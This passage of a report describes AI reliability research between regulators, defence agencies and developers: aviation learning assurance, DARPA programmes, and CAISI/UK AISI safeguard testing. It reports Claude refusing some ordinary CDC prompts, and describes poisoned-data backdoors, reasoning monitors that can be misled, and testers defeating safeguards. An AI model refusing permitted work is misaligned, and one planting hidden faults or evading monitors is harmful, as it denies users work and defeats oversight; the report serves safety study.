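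5. They evaluate that model on the test data, which they have not used until now, and pass any failures they find to the safety engineers.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use, and connect it to the rest of the system.
8. They return to the data and verify independently that it covered the requirements and that the team used it correctly.
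9. They verify the finished system against the requirements from the first step.

Keeping validation and test data separate prevents engineers from adjusting a model until it happens to pass. Each time they change the model in response to a test result, they are in effect training it on the test data, and the score further overstates how well the model would perform on new data.

The second accuracy check is necessary because the model on the aircraft often differs from the one engineers trained. They may round the model's parameters to fewer digits or delete some of its connections so that it runs fast enough on a small computer. Either change can alter its answers.

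The checks on data partly substitute for the tracing of code in DO-178C, because engineers can link a group of images to a requirement even though they can't link a parameter to one. For example, if the network has to recognise runways surrounded by snow, they can count the images of such runways in the training data.

It is much harder to be sure that the list of conditions is complete. Altitude and time of day are easy to record, but Balduzzi and colleagues warned that such a list may miss features of the images that are hard to describe. They suggested also using a second learning program to find patterns in a large collection of unlabelled images. This can describe the conditions more fully, but people find the resulting description harder to interpret. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, still regarded defining the operating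 conditions and linking them to the network as a key challenge.

In flight, a monitor checks whether incoming images resemble the training data. It might reject an image that is too dark. Cima and colleagues wanted developers to calculate how often the monitor would fail to reject an unfamiliar image, because the claims about the network's accuracy don't apply to such images.

### What a generalisation bound promises

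A network that has memorised its training images may still fail on new ones. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new inputs, and EASA's staff called a guarantee of it "a crucial characteristic" of the whole approach in EASA slides from November 2020. The guarantee takes the form of a bound. If *A* is the model's average error on the development data and *B* is its average error on all the inputs it could meet in its operating conditions, the bound states that

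P(*B* − *A* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*.

The error in use will exceed the measured error by less than *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. More data allows a smaller *ε*.

The simplest case is a finished model tested on *n* new images. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives *n* = ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*ε*², where *ε* is how far the true error rate may exceed the measured rate and *δ* is the accepted chance that it exceeds it by more. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate, the engineers need about 15,000 images. For a tenth of a percentage point, they need 1.5 million. If they use the same images to choose the best of 100 models, they have to split *δ* across all 100, which raises the first figure to about 38,000.

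Theorists can also bound a model's error rate using only the training data and the number of different patterns that type of model can fit. A network with millions of parameters can fit so many patterns that the classical formulas often guarantee only an error rate below 100 per cent. Separate test data is therefore usually stronger evidence.

Even a correct bound covers only the average error, so it can hide a rare but dangerous weakness. Cima and colleagues note that a black helicopter is hard to see against a dark background. If such cases make up one in 200 test images, missing all of them adds only half a percentage point to a network's error rate. The bound, like the rule of three, also holds only for independent images from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

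### What the partners left open

Cima and colleagues said that the two projects had investigated every step of the W. They listed several problems for later, including what should happen when a developer retrains a network after certification, and how much less evidence a regulator should require for a less dangerous use. The projects covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so networks that keep learning in service would need further research.

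They thought the certification process was flexible enough for companies to submit the first applications anyway. That is plausible for a detector that stays the same for years, but a developer who wants to release a new version every few months would have to solve the retraining problem first or repeat most of the process each time.

### Further projects in the United States and Europe

The FAA's project with Daedalean ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and applied the method to the landing system. The FAA chose small private aircraft as a low-risk first use, and wanted to know whether a camera could guide a landing if GPS signals failed or an attacker faked them. In March 2021, the team flew eighteen approaches over two flights in Florida with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues reported that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The system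 also recognised a runway outside its training data from almost 5 km away, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concludes Joint FAA Project on Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance*.

The flights showed that the system could work on a real aircraft, but they were far too few to measure its reliability. By the rule of three, even eighteen perfect approaches would leave a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in six. The assessment was also not independent, because Daedalean wrote the report on its own system and process. The FAA printed a notice that the findings were not its policy.

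EASA and Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, used mathematical proof to check a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. In their 2023 report, the partners examined properties such as stability (a small change in the sensor readings should not cause a large change in the estimate) and monotonicity (the estimate should fall as the signs of wear increase). These properties are useful to prove because an engineer can state them exactly and a violation would be an obvious fault. Developers still need test data to show that the estimate is accurate.

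EASA also commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which ended in 2024, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The researchers looked for practical ways to judge whether data is complete and representative, and whether a model is robust and will generalise. Their examples extended EASA's evidence beyond one company's camera systems to speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance for drones.

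### From research to rules

EASA used the early results quickly. It published draft guidance on machine learning in April 2021, a month before the second Daedalean contract ended, and the final version in December. The guidance covered Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and used Daedalean's landing system as an example. In March 2024, EASA extended it to Level 2, in which a system can take decisions under human oversight. According to EASA, a proposed third edition adds more learning techniques and Level 3, in which the human may be at a remote site or absent.

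Binding rules have come more slowly. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 on its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal, written in response to the EU's AI Act, is a general framework with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

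Werner found that EASA states what developers have to achieve but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods to use in their daily work. This leaves developers free to adopt better methods, but they can't know in advance whether the regulator will accept the ones they choose.

An industry standard could fill part of this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, and it had more than 500 members by 2021. The committee expected to publish a process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, by the end of 2022, but the standard was still a draft in 2025.

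The FAA is considering another approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, built a safety argument around three "overarching properties". Intent means that the engineers have correctly described what the system should do, correctness means that the system does it in all foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The developer would have to argue for all three but could choose the evidence, so it would not have to trace a network's parameters as if they were code.

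Paul and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, and assumed the strictest safety level. They found the approach promising but said it needed more work. In July 2026, they also wrote that existing standards may not be adequate for AI. Daedalean had applied to the FAA for certification of a camera system some years earlier, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean the Vision of the Future AI Enhanced Cockpit*. Paul and colleagues' use of a hypothetical system is indirect evidence that neither the FAA nor EASA had since certified a learned component for a safety-critical function, because they could have studied a certified one instead.

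### What carries over to language models

The W-shaped process suits a system with one task. Daedalean's engineers could describe the inputs (daytime pictures of the sky), and a person could usually check the answers. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, and many requests have no single correct answer. Its developer also trains it on a huge body of text before anyone has chosen a particular high-stakes use, and rarely shares that text. An agency that buys the model therefore can't show that the training data covers its requirements.

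An agency can still use part of the method if it narrows the task. Suppose the agency uses a language model only to sort aircraft maintenance reports into ten categories. It can describe the inputs, label a test set and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which holds regardless of how the developer trained the model. The agency would also have to freeze the model, which conflicts with the Department of War's 30-day limit for fielding new versions.

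Daedalean can't sell a product that needs certification until a regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to learn early what evidence the regulator will require. A developer selling a language model to a military customer has no comparable reason if the customer wants the model quickly and decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

### The 737 MAX and delegated oversight

A regulator's power to refuse approval does little good if the regulator depends on the developer to reveal problems. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had certified the aircraft under a system of delegation, in which Boeing employees check designs for the agency while Boeing pays them.

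In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

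The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying despite its own evidence of the risk. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency warned pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

The practical case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need many more staff to do their work. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective. That December, Congress kept delegation but passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who acts for it and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

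EASA's research contracts gave Daedalean no authority to approve anything. But in joint research, a regulator may still adopt its partner's method as the standard and fail to notice what the method leaves out. EASA reduced that risk by working with other companies and inviting public comment on its drafts. However, the assumption that pilots will stay alert when working alongside a camera system resembles Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS. A regulator would need to test the assumption about alertness with real crews before relying on it.

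## How do defence agencies research AI reliability with developers?

In the US Department of War, one agency funds research on AI reliability, another office buys AI from developers, and a third judges whether weapons work. Developers have worked closely with the research agency, flying machine-learned controllers on an Air Force test jet and helping choose the questions for AI Forge, a research programme on the most advanced models. But when the Department tests a new version of Claude before using it, Anthropic's engineers do not take part.

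### Who funds, buys and tests

DARPA, the Department's research agency, pays universities and companies to try ideas that may fail. It does not equip the forces, so a method that works in a DARPA project does not reach them until another part of the Department adopts it.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI for use across the Department and runs some tests of its own. In January 2025, it reported on a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three language models and recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Military hospitals might use such models to summarise notes or answer medical questions. The trial shows what kinds of mistakes the models make, but not how often they would make them, because the participants looked for faults instead of sending a random sample of ordinary requests.

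The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the most independent of the three. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge their weapons. The director reports to both the Secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme can't enter full production until the director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective in combat conditions.

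In December 2024, the director's office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, Pete Hegseth, now the Secretary of War, cut the office's staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of new weapons, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left half as many people to question their test plans and check their favourable results. AI increases that work, since every new version of a model may need a new test and the Department wants new models within 30 days of release. The office may also never examine many AI purchases. A prototype agreement worth up to $200 million falls far below the spending threshold for a major programme, although the director can choose to oversee smaller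 programmes.

Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees DARPA and negotiated with Anthropic. Shared oversight may help research results reach buyers sooner. But it also puts one official in charge of both fielding AI quickly and much of the work that might show it isn't ready, which makes an independent test office more important.

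### How a fighter jet flew with learned controllers

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, dealt with learned components that encounter conditions their developers did not test. The researchers tried to prove what they could about a component during design, then used software to monitor it in service and update its assurance case as conditions changed.

In one project, engineers at Collins Aerospace added monitors to a neural network that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. The monitors could slow or stop the aircraft if the network seemed to be failing. This works on the ground because a stationary aircraft is usually safe, but a fighter in the air has to keep flying, so it needs something else to take over.

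DARPA faced this problem in another programme, Air Combat Evolution, which used learned controllers to fly a jet in practice dogfights. The developers included the companies Shield AI, EpiSci and PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their controllers learned by trial and error in simulated fights. The US Air Force Test Pilot School then flew them on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16.

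Engineers originally converted this jet to imitate other aircraft. A computer flies it using whatever control program they load, while the ordinary F-16 controls remain available. The learned controllers sent their commands through that computer. If the jet exceeded set limits, such as the force its frame could bear, the computer disconnected the experimental program and returned to the ordinary controls. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the program by hand. The developers had to make the controllers follow the rules that human pilots observe in practice fights, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft.

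Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, a learned controller flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

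The flights showed that a military can try an unproven controller on a real jet without relying on it for safety. They are weak evidence of how reliable the controllers were. Even if all 21 flights had been perfect, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in seven, and the team kept changing the software, so the flights did not all test the same system. The limits covered only the flying. A computer can easily measure speed, altitude and distance, but it could not use a simple limit to determine whether the other aircraft was hostile.

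Air Combat Evolution is a clear example of a defence partnership for reliability research. The developers had the AI controllers, and the Air Force had the jet, the test pilots and a safe place to fly.

### Mathematical guarantees and deliberate attacks

The taxiing and dogfighting programs each had one narrow task. DARPA also wants guarantees for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and began a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) to look for them. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises the usual practice of quizzing a model as if it were a person, because the model might answer differently if the questions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues later found this weakness in many of the agents they tested.

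AIQ's researchers are testing the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what a model can do. They also want to predict when and why an ability will fail to appear. This would go further than the generalisation bounds that EASA studied, which extend a test result only to new inputs from the same conditions. For example, if the Army had tested a model on questions about truck maintenance, it might be able to use a successful theory to predict how well the model would answer questions about helicopters.

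DARPA is working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on the programme and hopes to give users confidence in high-stakes settings. This is ambitious because a proof requires a precise description of the task, and people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody described in advance.

DARPA's CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules. For example, a neural network could estimate the damage to a bridge from photographs, and a reasoning program could then apply engineering rules to decide whether a tank may cross. An engineer could check every step of the reasoning but would still need test data for the neural network, because a wrong damage estimate could lead to an unsafe crossing even if the reasoning is correct.

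SABER, another DARPA programme, studies what happens when an enemy attacks the AI in a military vehicle. DARPA planned to form a team from several contractors and government staff to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone in exercises lasting at least seven days. The team might put a printed patch in front of a camera, corrupt the training data, or break into a sensor to alter its images. It would know everything about the target system in some exercises and almost nothing in others. DARPA would judge the team by how badly it degraded the vehicle's performance and the human supervisor's decisions.

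SABER does not cover language models. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme focused on discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories. They should expect small models of this kind on the drone and no generative ones. A typical subject for SABER would therefore be the air force's aircraft-labelling model rather than Claude. DARPA added that experience of attacking language models might still be somewhat useful to bidders.

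SABER also covers only part of reliability work, because it assesses vulnerabilities without fixing them. DARPA wrote that it was "not interested in defense" and that making the vehicles more robust was out of scope. The attackers will share what they learn with the vehicles' defenders, who would have to make repairs under another programme. SABER also plans to produce tools that the military can use to attack its own systems after the programme ends.

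Outsiders may learn little from the exercises, because participants need a Secret clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. This secrecy is reasonable, since a list of ways to blind American drones would help an enemy. But it makes it harder for developers outside the programme to use the findings to improve their own models.

### What AI Forge will study

AI Forge is the defence programme closest to the research Anthropic offered to do in February 2026. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, and with CAISI, which also has its own testing agreements with developers. The goal is AI that is "significantly more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings".

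The programme began with a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems that most needed research. DARPA published the results in June in a report, *AI Forge*, which doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether Anthropic took part. Also in January, the Department ordered its officials to put any-lawful-use clauses into AI contracts, so it was demanding the right to use the technology for every lawful purpose while discussing its limits with developers.

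DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. This is more convincing for problems that few commercial customers have, such as keeping a model working while an enemy jams its sensors. But hospitals and banks will also pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The report contains 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Many current methods show only that some feature of the input was associated with a decision. DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanism inside the model caused the decision, so that operators can predict what the model will do under stress.

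Suppose the aircraft-labelling model labels an airliner hostile. If engineers discover that the airliner's quick descent caused the mistake, they can predict that the model will make the same mistake near airports, test that prediction and retrain the model. If they know only that the airliner was descending quickly and flying at night, they can't tell which of the two caused the mistake.

Another interpretability challenge is tracing the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of steps. An agency often can't see inside the model it rents, so researchers have to do this from the outside. DARPA also wants programs that explain a model's behaviour automatically, but warns that they may produce fluent but false explanations. An operator who believes a false explanation could trust the model more than before they had any explanation.

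DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out what people intend. One challenge under this heading is measurement. DARPA wrote that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in real use. It asked for evaluations that predict this credibly and estimate both average performance and the risk of rare catastrophic failures. The results would become evidence in an assurance case.

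This is the problem that Butler and Finelli described for flight software, and DARPA does not claim to have solved it. The report also doesn't set a target failure rate for any challenge. Targets would be hard to choose for research this basic, but without them the agencies may struggle to agree on whether a project has succeeded.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working while someone attacks it. Developers train large models on much of the internet, and DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that all of this data is sound. An attacker who adds a few altered files might plant a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA therefore asks researchers to limit the damage from bad data, even when nobody can identify which data is bad. It also wants standard measures of robustness that are credible enough for officials to use when they certify systems.

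In one challenge, DARPA argues that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow when an enemy changes tactics. It asks researchers to find ways to stop the enemy from corrupting the model through the new data. In aviation, by contrast, EASA and Daedalean studied only networks that stay fixed in service, because further learning could invalidate a network's test results.

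In April 2023, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised a trial with Australia and the United States in which teams retrained AI models on drones in flight and exchanged models between countries. The trial showed that this is technically possible, but left open how a commander could know that a model was still reliable a few minutes after it had changed.

### How developers take part in AI Forge

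University teams will do most of the research. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, said in the agency's *AI Forge* (2026) that some research needs both massive scale and deep work on defence problems, and that neither companies nor universities can easily do it alone. The companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, while the universities have researchers with time for questions that won't lead to a product.

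A diagram by Marge (2026) in *Frontier AI for National Security* places the companies on a scientific advisory board and the national security agencies on a separate board. The listed contributions include computing power, operationally relevant data (presumably from the agencies) and credits for using frontier models. In return, participants could receive intellectual property, early versions of software, access to new talent, and security clearances for their facilities.

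DARPA wrote on its *AI Forge* web page that the companies could also gain credibility in national security and help shape how the government verifies future AI systems. This creates a conflict of interest similar to the one Heidy Khlaaf saw in the 2025 prototype agreements, since a company could favour tests that its own models pass. AI Forge has some protection against this because DARPA and NSF officials lead the council that approves projects, and university teams carry them out. The teams are also expected to release their work under open licences, so outsiders can check it.

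The form of access to the models may limit what the teams can learn. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, projects in the first round will use models and computers through the cloud. Model credits normally pay for a model's answers, not for access to its parameters. The answers are enough to study how a model fails, but a team that wants to find the mechanism behind a decision needs the parameters. Unless a company grants special access, such a team would have to study a model whose parameters are public and hope that the findings also apply to the models the military uses.

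Projects go through several stages:

1. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the programme, sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined.
2. Each university may submit one proposal of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The governing council invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day", where they present their plans.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
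5. The teams work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

National laboratories can't take part. Team leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the principal investigator must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Companies can join a team as partners if Riverside Research approves, so a developer's engineers could work on a project directly.

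In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave universities an expected range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards each year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding cloud computing costs. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, less than a tenth of the maximum value of one prototype agreement from July 2025.

DARPA will revise the list of challenges every six months. This should keep the questions current, but a 12-month project may still end with findings about models that the Department has already replaced. A general method for measuring reliability would remain useful after the models are replaced, unlike a table of one model's error rates.

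Universities responded quickly to DARPA's June request for information, which drew nearly 130 replies, and the first call for proposals had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The programme's website then listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. AI Forge had produced an agreed list of problems and a way to fund research on them, but it was too early to know whether it would make any model more reliable.

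### What the prototype agreements require

The Department's largest direct arrangements with frontier developers are the four prototype agreements of 2025. The Department awarded one to OpenAI in June and one each to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to integrate and optimise AI across the Department. By then, defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude for about a year. Since March 2025, the Department had also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

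The published provisions deal with reliability only indirectly. They include duties to forecast risks and exchange performance data, which could help a developer find and fix faults. A direct requirement, such as that a prototype fail less than once in 1,000 uses, would oblige the two sides to agree on the operating conditions and collect enough evidence to test whether the prototype met it.

Military laboratories also sign research agreements with smaller developers. In October 2026, *Thread AI partners with US Army on Fire Control Systems* (Daws, 2026) reported on an agreement between the software company Thread AI and the Army's Armaments Center. They plan to develop reasoning tools for fire-control systems, which help soldiers aim weapons. The announced purpose is to build the tools, but the work could include measuring how often they fail.

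### How the Department tests a new Claude model

Court records give an unusually detailed account of how a frontier model enters military service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the testing of each new Claude model. The court issued the order in August 2026, in a case about the government's decision to stop using Anthropic's products. The account rests largely on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute.

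Anthropic trains the model and supplies it to the Department or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Department test the model's security and evaluate it independently before approving it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

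Once Claude Gov is in service, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model doesn't change by itself either, so any improvement requires replacing it with a new model. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

Under this arrangement, the evaluators are independent of the developer, which meets Khlaaf's objection to companies assessing their own products. Because the deployed model is fixed, a test result also stays valid as long as the Department uses the model for the same tasks in the same conditions.

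The number and choice of prompts limit what the evaluations can show. If evaluators used 300 independent prompts and found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 per cent. That bound may be low enough for summarising reports that an analyst will check, but it is far too high for choosing targets. Evaluators also have to repeat the tests for each new model, and they would need separate trials with real users to learn whether people notice the model's mistakes.

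The arrangement is poor for research because Anthropic's engineers, who could find out why Claude fails, learn of a failure only if the Department tells them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over its usage restrictions. This suggests the customers were satisfied, but it is weaker evidence that the model was reliable, because users don't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

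Feedback can reveal obvious faults, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with the government and other companies to adapt the model to the agency's work. Users notice a refusal at once, but Anthropic might never learn of a plausible but wrong answer about an enemy's position, even if the answer did serious harm.

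Independent testing can also miss faults that someone has hidden. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael argued that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, meaning secret ways to control it. The court found that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. Testing might fail because, as DARPA noted in the AI Forge report, a fault planted in training data may appear only in particular circumstances, which evaluators could easily fail to reproduce. But every developer's models carry this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

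## What have government AI institutes and frontier developers done together?

Since 2024, government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested the most advanced AI models, often before release, and developers have fixed weaknesses that the testers found. The testers mostly checked whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or whether an attacker could get past its safeguards. They have published very little about how often models fail at ordinary work.

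### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The partners would also study how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

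The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and changed its instructions. CAISI was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI development but kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

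In 2024, NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to reduce them when it described the purpose of the agreements. In 2026, it instead emphasised national security and said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Both sets of agreements provide for joint research, which could include work on reliability, but NIST did not mention reliability in either announcement.

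On 27 February 2026, the president ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but CAISI continued to work with the company. In May, a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing". Officials can test a model for dangers without relying on it for their own work, which may explain why the partnership with Anthropic continued.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to develop a separate, classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet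 it. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because these centres don't depend on developers for money.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

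### Britain's agreements and the Alignment Project

Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were broad, and also covered the use of AI in public services. Google DeepMind's agreement with UK AISI, signed in December, was more clearly about research. The partners planned to share models, data and ideas, and to publish joint work on three topics:

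- how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a problem;
- how a model can harm people's wellbeing even when it follows their instructions;
- how AI might affect the economy, which the partners would study by simulating real tasks.

The work on monitoring is the most relevant to reliability. If a model's written reasoning shows how it reaches a decision, a monitor might catch a mistake before the model acts on it. But the reasoning can leave out what determined the decision, so researchers have to find out when monitors can rely on it.

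UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. UK AISI then announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries.

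Like AI Forge, the Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study problems that concern both governments and developers. Alignment overlaps with reliability because even a highly capable model can fail if it pursues the wrong goal. Much of the work is basic research, however, and the first grants are too recent to judge by their results.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins when a developer gives testers access to a model, often before its public release. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with versions that have reduced safeguards or none. If the ordinary version refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether the model could have answered it. With the safeguards reduced or removed, they can see what an attacker might obtain if those safeguards failed.

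Some tests have to take place in classified settings because testers may need secret information to check, for example, an answer about nuclear weapons. In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). CAISI's agreements with developers also allow classified testing.

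CAISI brings in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security. These specialists can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. CAISI can then report problems to the developer, which decides what to change. CAISI can also test the model again after release.

The American and British AI institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. They published a summary and a technical report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which covered cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development.

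By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first memoranda. Only a small share appears to be public, though an exact count is impossible because NIST did not list the evaluations behind its total. The two institutes published a joint report on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, a month before their report on o1. CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without the developer's help because anyone could download them.

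CAISI later stopped publishing such reports, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to an Associated Press article in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It makes sense to keep a detailed account of a weakness secret, but much less sense to withhold an error rate for summarising medical records, which a hospital could use to choose a model.

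### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best evidence that these partnerships improve products comes from two accounts that the companies published on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless.

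UK AISI repeatedly tested a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. Their technical staff met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers internal guidance, models with some of the safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor its products. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes technical documents, early versions of its classifiers, and the scores that the classifiers assigned to each request. The teams were in touch every day at critical times. Anthropic fixed several of the faults they found, and in one case redesigned its safeguards to address a class of weaknesses.

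These are the companies' own accounts, but NIST also credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the full system, and developing those techniques set off many warnings. Neither company published failure rates from before and after the work, so outsiders know that it fixed particular faults but can't calculate how much the risk fell.

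An air force could use the same cycle to improve its aircraft-labelling model, with the developer's engineers retraining the model after each round of tests. But the air force would need many more trials than the security testers, who only had to find weaknesses, because it would have to measure the model's error rate.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

From April 2024, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing in a secure environment whether Anthropic's Claude could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic and the NNSA then jointly developed, as a safeguard, a classifier that tries to distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

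Anthropic found the exchange of information harder than the technical work. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They solved this problem in five steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, using examples from the NNSA.
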